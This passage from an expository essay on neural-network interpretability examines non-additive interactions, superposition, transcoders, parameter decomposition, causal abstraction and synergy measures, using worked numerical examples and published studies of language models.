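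Whether s is a better part than a and b depends on what they represent. Suppose both units respond to dogs in photographs and always rise and fall together. The network then has one feature, and the interaction appears only because the analyst has split it in two. Now suppose a responds to the word "not" and b to the word "good". These words can occur separately, but each makes a difference only when the other is present. Describing the unit by s removes the interaction in the dog example, but in the word example it only moves the interaction into the threshold.

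We need evidence about real networks to tell whether non-additivity comes from badly chosen parts. Finding new parts whose effects add up isn't enough, because any continuous function can be made additive with suitable variables. The new parts should also help us predict something else, such as what happens when someone changes the network.

### More features than units

We have good reason to suspect that single units are poor parts, because networks seem to represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) explains that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the units' activity. If there are more features than units, these directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap.

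Two units, for example, can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. Suppose a later unit detects the first feature by applying ReLU to the first unit's value. If only the first feature is present, the result is 1. If only the second is present, the first unit's value is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the overlap causes no error. If both are present, the vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the result is 0.5 instead of 1.

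The four-corner calculation gives 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. The features add exactly in the vector but interact when the later unit processes it. This interaction does little harm to the network if the features seldom occur together. It is more of a problem for ablation, because removing the first of the two units damages all three features at once.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found early evidence that some pairs of neurons are easier to interpret together than either neuron is alone. They studied a layer of 256 neurons in an image-recognition network. For each neuron, they measured how similar the five images that activated it most were to one another. They then did the same for the summed activity of every possible pair. Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two neurons, but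 a good fraction scored higher. In some of the higher-scoring pairs, the two neurons were uncorrelated, so they weren't just duplicates.

This fits superposition, but 256 neurons make 32,640 pairs, so some will look interpretable by chance. Klindt and colleagues also compared neurons with directions found by grouping similar patterns of activity. These directions were more interpretable than the neurons, even in untrained networks. A set of similar images therefore doesn't prove that training produced a feature.

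### Adding up features

Features may involve many more than two units, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for directions automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a vector from inside the model as

vector ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature. There can be millions of directions, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. The vector is then a sum of features plus an error. This describes what the vector contains, but not how the next layer computes new features from it.

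The error can be large. Leo Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activity in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training computation.

A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features, instead of reconstructing the input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can add to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

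When 10 million of these features replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. The altered model then gives exactly the original output, and each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the errors. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

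The sum is exact only before each feature's threshold is applied. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 1, and it receives 0.7 from one earlier feature and 0.6 from another. Its strength is 1.3, which the graph correctly divides into 0.7 and 0.6. But as with the inputs to the AND unit, removing either contribution switches the feature off, reducing its strength by the full 1.3.

The exact match with the original output also proves very little, because a transcoder with no features at all would match too, with the errors supplying everything. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the altered model might use different mechanisms from the original, so they changed the strength of particular features and checked whether other features and the output responded as expected from the graph. These experiments provide much better evidence than the match, and their results generally agreed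 with the graph in direction and rough pattern, with some exceptions.

The graphs are also incomplete. An error has no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show where it came from. The attention weights are held fixed, so the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. For example, the 18-layer model correctly continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

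Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues usually keep about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

The features also depend on how many the analyst allows. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more features, the transcoders used nearly all the new ones, often to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could have one feature for each training example, and would then list the network's answers without explaining them.

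### A linear map for every prompt

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) fixes enough of a language model's internal values to turn the whole calculation for one prompt into a linear map. The method uses no trained features.

Many models use the function Swish(x) = x × sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid acts as a gate between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we hold the gate at 0.88, the function becomes 0.88x, which is linear and still gives 1.76 at x = 2. Golden holds all the gates, attention weights and normalisation scales fixed in this way. The model's final vector is then a sum of one term per token, each a matrix multiplied by that token's starting vector.

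He tested this on several families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the sum differed from the true output by about one part in a million. As with the attribution graphs, this accuracy proves little by itself, because for any nonzero starting vector and any output, some matrix turns one into the other.

Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary choice because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect. Many of these directions corresponded to relevant words, such as "bridge", "Golden" and "highway".

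He also took a matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed in its effect while the models processed other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about going to New York, described a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The matrix evidently represented the idea of the bridge, but Golden calls these pilot results and reports only three examples.

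The main limitation is that each map works for only one prompt. With the gate fixed at 0.88, the Swish example gives −1.76 at x = −2, where the true value is −0.24. Golden says the matrices change greatly even a short distance from the original input. He thinks this matters less for text, because prompts are made of whole tokens with nothing between them. But then changing even one word is a large jump, and the old matrices can't predict its effect. The interactions remain in how the matrices change from one prompt to the next.

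### Layers that multiply

Another approach is to build the model from operations that are easier to analyse. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs for each unit and multiplies them. A unit with two inputs might compute

(2a + b)(a + 3b) = 2a² + 7ab + 3b².

Sharkey shows that every output of such a layer is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of two inputs or the square of one. The coefficients (2, 7 and 3 in the example) come directly from the weights and do not depend on the input values. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, an analyst generally has to run the layer to find out which units are on.

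Bilinear layers still have interactions, but they limit them to pairs of inputs and make each one explicit. A single bilinear unit can compute XOR as (x − y)(x − y).

One drawback is that developers have to train the model this way from the start. Sharkey cites 2020 experiments by Noam Shazeer, in which language models with bilinear layers did at least as well for their size as models with ReLU, but slightly worse than models with SwiGLU, a gated alternative. The models had only about 120 million parameters, and Sharkey didn't know of any tests at larger scales.

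The number of terms is also a problem. If the input is a vector of 768 numbers, each output has 295,296 possible terms. Two bilinear layers in sequence produce terms with up to four factors, and three produce terms with up to eight. A transformer with bilinear layers also has softmax in its attention heads. Sharkey's result makes one layer much easier to describe, but an analyst still has to find a few important terms among very many.

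### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights instead of its activity. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent measures how much of one direction is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of another direction to its output.

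The weights therefore add up exactly for every input. But a matrix can be split into a sum in endless ways, so this can't show that the subcomponents are natural parts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one component for each training text, which gives the right output for that text by itself, and a final component that makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without revealing anything about how the model works.

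To rule out such cases, they use a second network to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each token. They require that all the others be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most. The useless decomposition fails because switching on components meant for other texts would change the output.

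The requirement also prevents a mistake that single or joint ablations can cause. If one component raises an output and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though removing only one would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues would count both as necessary.

The trained decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Its accuracy depended on how many of the other subcomponents were kept. In the table, a lower loss means better prediction, and the last column gives the share of the original model's training computation that produces the same loss.

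| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed subcomponents | 2.94 | 12% |

The difference between a loss of 2.94 and 2.71 is substantial, because the model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned later. The adversary could also still change the predictions greatly. Their divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means no change, was a moderate 0.83 after 20 steps of searching but 40 after 320 steps, so some supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter in combination.

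On the other hand, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers raised the limit eightfold, whereas transcoders used more features when given more. This is some of the best evidence that the subcomponents reflect the network's structure more than the analyst's settings.

Transcoders also needed more active parts than parameter decomposition to reach the same accuracy when the researchers trained each method in its usual way. This difference disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, although parameter decomposition still did better on tests that differed from its training.

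### Better parts for attention

Parameter decomposition also helps with attention, which the attribution graphs don't explain. It writes the query and key weights as sums of subcomponents, so each attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, as in a bilinear layer.

One such pair in the second layer made the model attend to recent tokens. The pair's weights were largest in one head but also substantial in others. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated the attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. The heads were the wrong parts to analyse in this case, because studying them one by one would have divided a single source of behaviour into several. Softmax still acts on the total score, though, so the attention weights don't add up in the same way.

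Bushnaq and colleagues also studied how the model closes brackets. After the text "< u , v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They removed the two subcomponents that contributed most directly to this prediction, first separately and then together. The log-odds here are calculated from their probabilities:

| Removed | Probability of ">" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| First | 0.158 | −1.67 |
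| Second | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

For the probabilities, the four-corner calculation gives 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.192, so the effects don't add. For the log-odds, it gives 0.19 + 1.67 + 1.14 − 3.03 = −0.03, so with these parts and this scale, the interaction is tiny compared with the effects themselves. That might be partly luck, since this is one prompt and the earlier subcomponent also feeds into the later one.

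The same example shows how easily an analyst can underestimate the number of parts involved. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to predict ">" when all the others were switched off, but they failed completely when the adversary could switch the others partly back on. A graph that still worked against the adversary had 158 subcomponents.

Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the manual edit. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples caused less disturbance than the edit near emoticons but more in the rest of the text. The researchers say they picked an easy case, so the experiment shows that such edits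 are possible but not that they generally work well.

### Interactions between the new parts

The subcomponents can still interact at the MLPs' nonlinear units. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how much each pair interacts there, based on whether the two subcomponents affect the same units and are active at the same time. Most pairs had low scores. The high scores were mainly within groups of related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The second layer had particularly many high scores.

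The researchers suggest a reason for this pattern. If one part of a model recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another does arithmetic with months, an interaction between them would cause mistakes, so training should discourage it. This is plausible, and it would leave analysts with many small groups of interacting parts to study instead of one enormous one. But the estimate doesn't measure how much an interaction changes the model's output, and the researchers call it crude and preliminary.

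Related subcomponents may interact because some features aren't single directions. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at about 51°, Wednesday at 103° and so on. To find what comes two days after Tuesday, the model can add 103° to 51° and get 154°, which is Thursday. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported circles like this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in 2024.

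In terms of angles, this calculation is a simple sum. But the circle lies in a plane, so locating a day takes two directions, with strengths cos θ and sin θ. If φ is the angle to add, the new strength in the first direction is

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ,

which contains two products. A method that treats each direction as a separate feature will therefore find interactions. It could instead assign a separate feature to each of the seven days, but a list of seven features would leave out their order, which is what makes the sum work.

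Here the interactions do come from the choice of parts, and the angle is the better variable. But the angle isn't a weighted sum of the units, so a search for single directions can't find it. Bushnaq and colleagues can group subcomponents into larger, multidimensional components, and they report that parameter decomposition has recovered known multidimensional mechanisms in small artificial models. They seldom used the grouping in their language model because they could understand most subcomponents individually.

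## What would show that a network has autonomous higher-level features?

Parameter decomposition divides a network into better small parts. Whether a network also has higher-level features that predict and control its behaviour depends on how much detail about its units we can ignore, which is a separate question from whether the units' effects add. Consider four functions of 100 units, each of which is on (1) or off (0):

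| Function | Additive? | Is it enough to know how many units are on? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the units | Yes | Yes |
| Binary number, x₀ + 2x₁ + 4x₂ + … + 2⁹⁹x₉₉ | Yes | No |
| Majority vote, which is 1 if more than 50 units are on | No | Yes |
| Random function, with a coin toss to set the output for each pattern | No | No |

The mean depends only on the count of active units. About 10²⁹ patterns have exactly 50 units on, and all of them give a mean of 0.5.

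The binary number is just as additive, since each unit contributes a fixed amount. But every pattern gives a different total, so we can work out the state of every unit from the total. Rounding the total would let us ignore some units, but we would still have to track the others one by one.

A majority vote of 100 units fails the four-corner test. If 49 of the other 98 units are on, the calculation for the last two gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and if 50 are on, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. But the number of units that are on still determines the result, and you can control the vote through that count by switching on any units until 51 are on. The count resembles a weakly emergent feature in Wilson's sense, since it has only some of the powers of the full pattern.

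The random function is also non-additive, but it almost certainly has no useful summary. A useful summary would need a short definition and a short table of results, which together would form a short description of the function. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible functions and far fewer short descriptions, so most functions don't have one. The chance that a random function has a description even 20 bits shorter than its full table is less than one in a million.

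Additivity therefore neither guarantees an autonomous feature nor rules one out.

### Swapping a value between two runs

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which variable plays the role of the count. Researchers can test a guess using causal abstraction. They write down a simple algorithm with named variables, then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

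Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has a variable B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and it answers "yes" when B₁ = B₂. This last step is the opposite of XOR, so B₁ and B₂ interact strongly. The test has four steps:

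1. Run the algorithm on a base input, such as circle, circle, star, star. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a source input, such as circle, square, star, star. Here B₁ is 0.
3. Run the base input again, but with the value of B₁ from the source. The answer is now "no".
4. Make the same swap in the network, by copying the activity that supposedly represents B₁ from the source run into the base run. If the guess is right, the network's answer also changes to "no".

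Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure approximate matches between the two.

Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged are just as important. If the source begins with square, square, B₁ is still 1, so the answer should stay "yes" even though squares and circles produce different activity. If the answer changes, the network is using some detail that B₁ leaves out, and B₁ isn't autonomous.

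Geiger and colleagues hand-build a small network that passes the test. Its first two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if x₁ = x₂, and otherwise one is positive, so B₁ corresponds to the two units together.

In trained networks, the variables seldom match groups of units so neatly. In earlier work on a network trained for this task, Geiger and others found no groups of units that matched the variables, but found a match after rotating the space of the units' activity. A rotation replaces the units with weighted combinations of them, much as x + y and x − y replaced the positions of the two masses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes this method, called distributed alignment search. The researcher rotates the activity from both runs, swaps some of the new coordinates, and rotates back before the network continues. Training adjusts only the rotation,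 to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Researchers can test other candidates in the same way, including sparse autoencoder features and the interactions that Zhang's group calls concepts.

A perfect match between an algorithm and a network isn't always informative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, so the algorithm also has to be simpler than the network. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a match also doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To show that, the researcher has to assign each variable its own block of the network.

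### Maps that can find anything

A rotation is a very limited kind of map, and a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow any invertible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

The proof's other assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. The network must have enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

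Roughly, the proof works because a layer's activity then identifies the input exactly, so a flexible enough map can decode the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs and store it in a chosen coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can compute the algorithm's output and return some activity that makes the network produce the same output. Interleaving the digits of x and y uses the same trick.

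Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the matching-pairs task, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. They then studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task ("John gave a drink to"). Their algorithm for this task had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Flexible maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though untrained models can't do the task.

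The choice of map also affects where a variable seems to be. In a trained three-layer network, rotations found the matching-pairs variables in the early layers, but accuracy fell substantially in the third. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny circuit to show the difficulty. One of its variables, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, gives the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit has no separate step for the second pair, but D₁ equals D₂ exactly when that pair matches, so relabelling the variables turns the circuit into the step-by-step algorithm. However, changing B₁ in the relabelled version requires rewriting the circuit's rules as well as setting a value. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps, and ask which class makes for good explanations.

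Researchers have suggested several restrictions:

- **Allow only linear maps.** This is reasonable if networks store features as directions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that needed a nonlinear map. (A linear map with two coordinates can find even the circle of weekdays.)
- **Compare simple and complex maps.** In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was almost perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close only as the model learned the task, which suggests that they were picking up something the model had learned.
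- **Test the map on new cases.** When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, so it had probably memorised the names.
- **Measure how much a map can memorise.** Researchers have borrowed this control from older work on probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity.

None of these is conclusive on its own. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. But a simple map that works on new inputs and fails on an untrained copy of the network is much better evidence than a high score alone.

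### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction n controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the verb is plural when n is above 0, and all the sentences have singular subjects with n = −0.5. A masculine sentence is at (−1, −0.5) and a feminine one at (1, −0.5). If we replace only the part of the masculine sentence's activity along the diagonal between the two axes with the feminine value, the sentence moves by (1, 1) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the verb's number, but the swap created that link. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite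 feature.

They found one in Pythia-1B for this same nonsensical rule, and a more worrying one in arithmetic. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column. Other researchers had proposed that language models use a carry variable too. If so, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations didn't reveal such a variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map did.

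Removing the two dimensions that this map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need the map's two dimensions to add, although Sutter and colleagues note that other components might have compensated, as in the Hydra effect. The carry variable looks even less real because the same kind of map could use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

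They also suggest comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two lined up for a real feature, such as the subject's grammatical number, but were at right angles for the parasites.

These results make evidence for any single variable harder to get, but they also show which tests are needed. A swap shows that a variable is sufficient to change the output. A researcher should also remove the variable to check that the behaviour gets worse, and try the same search on a rule the model certainly doesn't follow.

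### Does the higher level predict itself?

Causal abstraction needs a proposed algorithm, but Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from a system that changes over time and ask whether a coarse-grained variable is enough to account for its own future. They use software as an analogy. After the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing.

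Suppose the same 100 units are arranged in a ring. If every unit switches to the majority value at each step, the next count is 100 or 0, and you can predict which from the present count. If instead a unit is on at the next step only when both its neighbours are on now, the next count also depends on how the active units are arranged. With 50 units on, the next count is 50 if every second unit is on, but 48 if the active units form a single block.

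Both rules are non-additive, but an additive rule can fail as well. If every unit copies the first one, the next count is 100 times that unit's value, which the present count doesn't determine.

Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure:

- **Informational closure** means that the variable's own past predicts its future as well as the complete detailed past does. In symbols, I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), where Z is the coarse variable, X is the full system and I measures shared information.
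- **Causal closure** means that every difference in the detailed past that matters to the future of Z is already visible in the past of Z. An experimenter can then control Z without looking at the details.
- **Computational closure** concerns simplified models of the two levels. Group together all pasts that lead to the same forecast, and call each group a state. A level is computationally closed if each of its states is a group of the detailed system's states.

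They prove that the first two are equivalent. For variables that depend only on the system's present state, both imply computational closure, but a level can be computationally closed without being causally closed.

Closure comes very close to what "autonomous" should mean, but some closed variables are trivial. Pure noise is closed because nothing predicts its future, so its own past does as well as anything else. A variable that never changes is closed too. Rosas and colleagues screen out these cases by looking at the simplified model, which has only one state for noise or a constant.

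Causal closure also supports claims about interventions only if the detailed description leaves nothing out. That condition is very hard to meet for brains, but researchers can record every value in an artificial network. Rosas and colleagues apply the theory to small neural models of memory, among other systems. To apply it to a language model, researchers would first have to decide whether time runs from layer to layer or from token to token, and a variable might be closed in one sense but not the other.

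### Is the higher level a stronger cause?

In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a bolder test based on effective information. This measures how much information a system's next state carries about its present one when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. If a coarse description of the system scores higher than the detailed one, Hoel calls this causal emergence.

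Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth, it always stays where it is. Its effective information is 0.54 bits. If the first seven are grouped into a single state, the system has two states and never moves between them. The present state can then be determined from the next one, so the effective information rises to 1 bit.

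The increase comes entirely from how often the experimenter picks each state. The eighth state gets one trial in eight in the detailed description and one in two in the coarse description. If we keep the original proportions, the coarse description also scores 0.54. With matched proportions, it can never score higher than the detailed one, because grouping states can only lose information. Hoel's defenders could reply that someone who can act only at the higher level has no reason to favour one of its states. But then the two scores come from different sets of experiments, and a higher score doesn't show that the coarse variable has any causal influence beyond that of the details.

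*Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) notes that a coarse-graining can also score highly without any real emergence, if it discards so much detail that each remaining state simply repeats itself.

In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to search for coarse variables that score well. From brain scans of people watching a film clip, it learned to summarise the activity in a single number. Here the network was a tool for studying brains, so the result isn't evidence about features inside networks.

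### What only the parts together reveal

Another group of researchers looks for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. The standard example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent coin tosses, you can't predict the output better than chance from either input alone, but you can determine it from both, so XOR has one bit of synergy.

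Partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about a target into four amounts, which are redundant (available from either source), unique to the first, unique to the second, and synergistic. But there are only three equations for these four unknowns. They fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is the information from both sources minus the two separate amounts. For two coin tosses, in bits:

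| Target | From both | From x alone | From y alone | Synergy minus redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| x + y | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x + 2y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows that synergy and non-additivity are different. The function x + y is additive, but if redundancy can't be negative, it has at least half a bit of synergy. If x is 1, the sum could be 1 or 2, and you need y to know which.

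To measure synergy and redundancy separately, researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the amounts of information that each input alone gives about the target. AND then has 0.5 bits of synergy, but it would have only 0.19 if we counted independent coins as sharing no information. For x + 2y, the common definition gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although this target only lists the two inputs. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that the definition may not suit every case and that no alternative is best for all purposes.

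### Synergistic cores in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy inside models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. The models wrote 100-token replies to six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to imagining life underwater. At each token, the researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. (For DeepSeek they used experts, blocks of units that the model selects between, instead of heads.) They measured how much synergy and redundancy each pair of heads showed over time, and ranked the heads by the balance between synergy and redundancy in their pairs.

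Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. Brain researchers had reported a similar contrast between regions involved in complex thought and those that handle senses and movement. In Pythia-1B the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so the transformer's design alone doesn't explain it.

The more synergistic heads also seem to matter more. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to redundant heads lowered them least.

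In a last experiment, the researchers trained only half the heads of a small mathematical model at a time, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half beat training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by about 5. When the model learned from worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

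This is reasonable evidence that the ranking picks out important heads, but it is less clear that synergy makes them important. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from every depth, so heads there might matter more for some other reason. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help, much as Gong and colleagues matched their random heads to the name movers by depth.

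The measurements also use only the length of each vector and ignore its direction, which carries most of the content. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues accept that this is a simplification. Their analysis covers only pairs, but if an output is 1 when an odd number of three independent inputs are on, no pair of inputs carries any information about it. It is unclear which definition of redundancy they used, because their methods section gives one and Riedl and Rosas, describing the same study, give another. For x + 2y, both definitions give one bit of synergy.

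Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task, and they then treat any positive amount as enough. They may use the word that way, but synergy in this sense isn't autonomy. The random function of 100 units has nearly the maximum synergy possible for a function with one output bit, since all the units together determine the output and knowing even 50 of them gives almost no information about it. Yet the output depends on every unit's state, and the function has no useful higher level.

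Autonomy also doesn't require synergy. Suppose 100 units always share one value, all on or all off, and keep it from step to step. That shared value is a good higher-level variable, because you can read it from any unit and ignore the rest. One of Riedl and Rosas's tests takes the information a variable gives about its own future and subtracts the information each unit separately gives about that future. Here the result is 1 − 100 = −99 bits. They acknowledge that redundancy lowers this score.

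They also describe information decomposition as a complement to causal abstraction, which seems the right way to use it. Researchers could use a ranking of heads by synergy to decide where to look. To show that a synergistic core contains an autonomous feature, they would still have to propose a variable that its heads carry, swap that variable's value between prompts, and get the predicted answer on prompts they hadn't used to find the variable.

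## Does non-additive behaviour limit explanation from the parts?

Researchers who find a higher-level variable usually still want to know how the network's smaller parts produce it. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that this is the wrong focus. They see neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, that people should study from the top down. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by working out what every neuron contributed.

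Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down method called representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, a researcher records a model's activity on honest and dishonest statements, averages each set and subtracts the dishonest average from the honest one. Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activity should make its answers more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott say they have used the method to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

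Their argument has several premises, and only some of them concern non-additivity:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Countless weak nonlinear connections make the whole more than the sum of its parts | Non-additivity |
| Models often behave much the same without entire layers, so organisation matters more than single components | Non-additivity |
| Nobody can squeeze terabytes of weights into an explanation that a person can hold in mind | Size |
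| Short explanations leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie | Size |
| Analysing one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model took months | Cost |
| More than a decade of methods has produced excitement but no lasting results | Record so far |

The comparison with the weather would work even if the system were additive. The energy of a thin gas is almost exactly the sum of its molecules' energies, but nobody tracks those molecules either, because there are too many and the average is usually enough. Representation engineering relies on averaging, subtracting and adding, so non-additivity is a strange reason to prefer it.

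The premise about layers is true, but it is weaker evidence against explaining a network from its parts than it seems. Redundancy and compensation make tests of single components misleading, but researchers can still detect both by ablating several components together, as with GPT-2's backup heads.

The poor record is a better reason for doubt. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind gave them lower priority. Some of the other examples are less relevant. Saliency maps, for instance, mark the parts of an image that matter most to a decision but don't trace any steps inside the network, so their failure is weak evidence against methods that do.

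A long run of failures to explain a behaviour from the parts could mean that no such explanation exists, that one exists but is too long for anyone to use, or that a short one exists but nobody has found it.

### Running the network by hand

It is hard to deny that an explanation from the parts exists. A forward pass, one run of a network from input to output, is a finite calculation that anyone with the weights can carry out step by step. A language model with 8 billion weights does roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation a second, this would take about 500 years, but it would give the right answer without any extra law for the whole network. Even if the output were weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, it would still follow from the parts, because his test allows derivation by simulation.

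One could reasonably object that a list of 16 billion sums is too long to explain anything, but additive calculations can be just as long.

### When is there a short explanation?

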